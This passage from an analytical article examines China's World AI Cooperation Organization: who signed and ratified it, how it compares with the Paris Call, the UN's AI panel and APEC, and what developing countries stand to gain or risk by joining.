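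Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight bring the original 29 to 37, but China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members in November. Another country may have signed without much publicity, or the original 29 may not have included China, whose foreign minister signed on the same day. However, Xinhua's English report seems to count China among the 29.

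The membership extends beyond China's closest partners. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies with strong ties to the West, and Vietnam has a long-running territorial dispute with China. But none of the countries named above belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and China is the only one of them that is home to a leading developer of AI models.

A country that signs a treaty of this kind is usually not bound until it ratifies or accepts the text under its own law, which many governments take years to do or never do. China was the first to ratify. Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to notify Beijing, the state news site Vesti reported. At least two of the 38 signatories had ratified or accepted it by early December.

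WAICO was not yet operating on 9 November, when Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would work to get it running and hoped more countries would join, according to Yicai. So far it has gathered signatures and ratifications but has no reported projects. Four and a half months is not slow for a treaty body. The International Organization for Mediation, which China also initiated, took nearly five months from its signing ceremony in May 2025 to its opening in Hong Kong.

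### Who attended, who praised and who committed

*WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organizations came to Shanghai in July. Fewer than a third of those delegations can have signed the WAICO agreement there. The others may have disliked it, needed more time, or come for investment and had no view on WAICO. International organizations may not have been eligible.

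UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the opening the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, which is polite but fairly noncommittal because it describes the organization's origin, not its merit. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, whose government had signed the day before, went much further, saying that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

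There was less to commit to at Wuzhen. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister and labor minister, spoke at the opening, although senior Western politicians have long been absent from the summit. Spain has been building ties with China for some time, and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez visited three times between 2023 and 2025. The coverage does not report that Díaz endorsed the Action Initiative or Li's remarks about an iron curtain, and her attendance would not represent the European Union's position.

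Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general who asked for tangible results, is a former Chinese diplomat, though UN staff may not take instructions from any government. His attendance is weaker evidence than Díaz's that China is persuading others, because his department routinely deals with development and digital access. The reports include no joint text from the meeting of ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries.

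American companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft came for business. Intel earned 29 percent of its revenue from China in 2024, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its hosts, whatever it thinks of their views on internet governance. Companies can exhibit at Wuzhen without taking a position on the 18 proposals.

Washington and Brussels appear to have said little or nothing in public about Li's speech, though the US position on this kind of diplomacy was already clear. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and to export American AI to allies. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

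Independent analysts, including Chatham House, have written more about WAICO and Chinese models than about the summit. Most accounts of Wuzhen came from Chinese state media, which had a strong incentive to treat attendance as support.

### The Paris Call, the UN appeal and APEC

Several governments were trying to organize AI cooperation that November, with quite different partners.

| Effort | Who takes part | What they accept |
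|---|---|---|
| WAICO, signed from 16 July | 38 states | Membership of a cooperation body, once they ratify |
| Action Initiative, 4 November | The World Internet Conference issued it; no reported signatories | Nothing binding |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Reports and discussion, but no rules |

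Far fewer states have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security than have joined WAICO, but its signatories include companies that build the most capable models. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). China, the United States, Google and Meta did not. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

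The Paris Call's signatories promised to tell one another about serious incidents, which is close to what Zeng Yi proposed at Wuzhen. An alert about a dangerous open model would be much more useful if it reached both groups, because both would have copies of the weights. The Paris Call currently gives OpenAI no obvious way to warn the Chinese lab that released the model or a hospital in Tanzania that runs it.

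The United States had its own group, the ten countries behind the AI declaration that prompted Mao Ning's remark about closed circles. China's Economic Daily complained on 15 November that AI governance was badly fragmented. The complaint is accurate, and WAICO has added to the fragmentation.

On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had praised WAICO four months earlier but evidently did not think it had met this need. He may have little influence over whether countries meet the deadline, because his term ends on 31 December 2026 and his successor will inherit the appeal.

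The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is one of the few places where the United States and China adopt texts together. APEC leaders approved an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at the Gyeongju meeting where Xi promoted WAICO. The initiative covers training, investment and wider use of AI. China hosted the 2026 meetings in Shenzhen, where any text on AI also needed American consent. APEC's commitments are voluntary, and because every member must agree to them, they tend to leave out subjects on which Washington and Beijing disagree, such as chip controls.

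### Whether WAICO supports the UN or competes with it

Chinese officials present WAICO as supporting the UN. The agreement refers to the UN Charter, and Xinhua lists the Global Digital Compact, a set of goals for technology that UN members adopted in 2024, among WAICO's tasks. Xi also said in Shanghai that the UN should have an important role in governing AI.

The UN already had its own AI governance process. General Assembly resolution 79/325, from August 2025, set out how an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance would work. The first Dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026, the month of the Shanghai signing. The panel issued a preliminary report that month assessing the evidence on AI's abilities, risks and effects.

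The best argument for WAICO as a supplement is that these bodies study and discuss AI but do not train engineers or supply weather-warning systems, and UN agencies are short of money for such practical work. The General Assembly also has to win over governments that do not want to take part in the project. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, but the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2.

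Xi's 2023 initiative supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI. Three years later, China instead created an institution outside that framework, based it in a Chinese city and invited other countries to sign. Beijing can reply that talks among 193 countries might have taken a decade, and that a body for cooperation is not the governing institution it had in mind. Even so, a country that proposes an organization, hosts it and ratifies first will shape its early practices in a way that no country can at the UN.

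Competition is most likely over technical standards. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the independent bodies ISO and IEC already write some AI standards. WAICO has not yet had to choose between adopting those standards and writing rival ones, and harmonizing can mean either. Adopting them and training regulators to use them would strengthen the existing system. If WAICO wrote rival standards, companies could face two sets of tests, and its 38 members might vote as a bloc in the older bodies.

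Diplomats' time is limited too. Guterres said in Shanghai that every nation needs "a seat at the table", but small countries also need staff to take part. A large foreign ministry can send one team to Geneva and another to Shanghai. Dominica, with about 70,000 people, may have one official who handles digital policy along with several other subjects, and any time that person spends on WAICO leaves less for the UN Dialogue.

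### What developing countries gain and risk

The Economic Daily's main argument for WAICO is that developing countries have too little say in how the world governs AI. The evidence for this is good. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI governance efforts outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven. For a government like Togo's, a founding seat in WAICO is clearly better than no seat anywhere, even if the organization turns out to be weak.

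The practical benefits could also be useful. A storm warning that arrives a few hours earlier can save lives, regardless of who wrote the software. Membership may give officials priority for training or a contact who can arrange computing time. But Xi offered the courses and MAZU to developing countries in general, and the July announcements don't limit them to members, so a country may be able to get most of what China has promised so far without joining.

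The drawbacks are harder to see in advance. A weather service that builds its procedures around MAZU will depend on China for updates and repairs, much as other users depend on American cloud companies. If its officials also learn to apply Chinese technical standards, changing suppliers later will cost more. China may never use this dependence for political ends, but a government with no alternative will have to consider that possibility whenever it disagrees with China.

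Training can also spread methods of governing. Freedom House, a US group that rates political freedom, reported in 2018 that officials or media figures from 36 of the 65 countries it studied had attended Chinese sessions on new media or information management. It said restrictive internet laws followed in some cases, though those governments may have wanted the laws anyway. An AI course on crop diseases could also include a module on filtering a chatbot's answers, so the published curriculum will be a better guide to this risk than the number of training places.

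Countries considering membership may also weigh their relations with Washington. The US chip rule of November requires licenses for five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members. The other three, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, are not among the WAICO members named above, so membership does not seem to be why countries were listed. A finance minister planning a large data center might still worry that American officials will consider membership when they decide on a license.

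Most governments will probably try to work with both sides, as Kazakhstan is doing. The agreement allows it, and a country that can buy from either side has more bargaining power. The 36 or so signatories that had not reported ratifying by early December also have some power over WAICO. They will get better answers about what the dues will be, how votes will work and whether the organization will follow ITU standards if they ask before they ratify.
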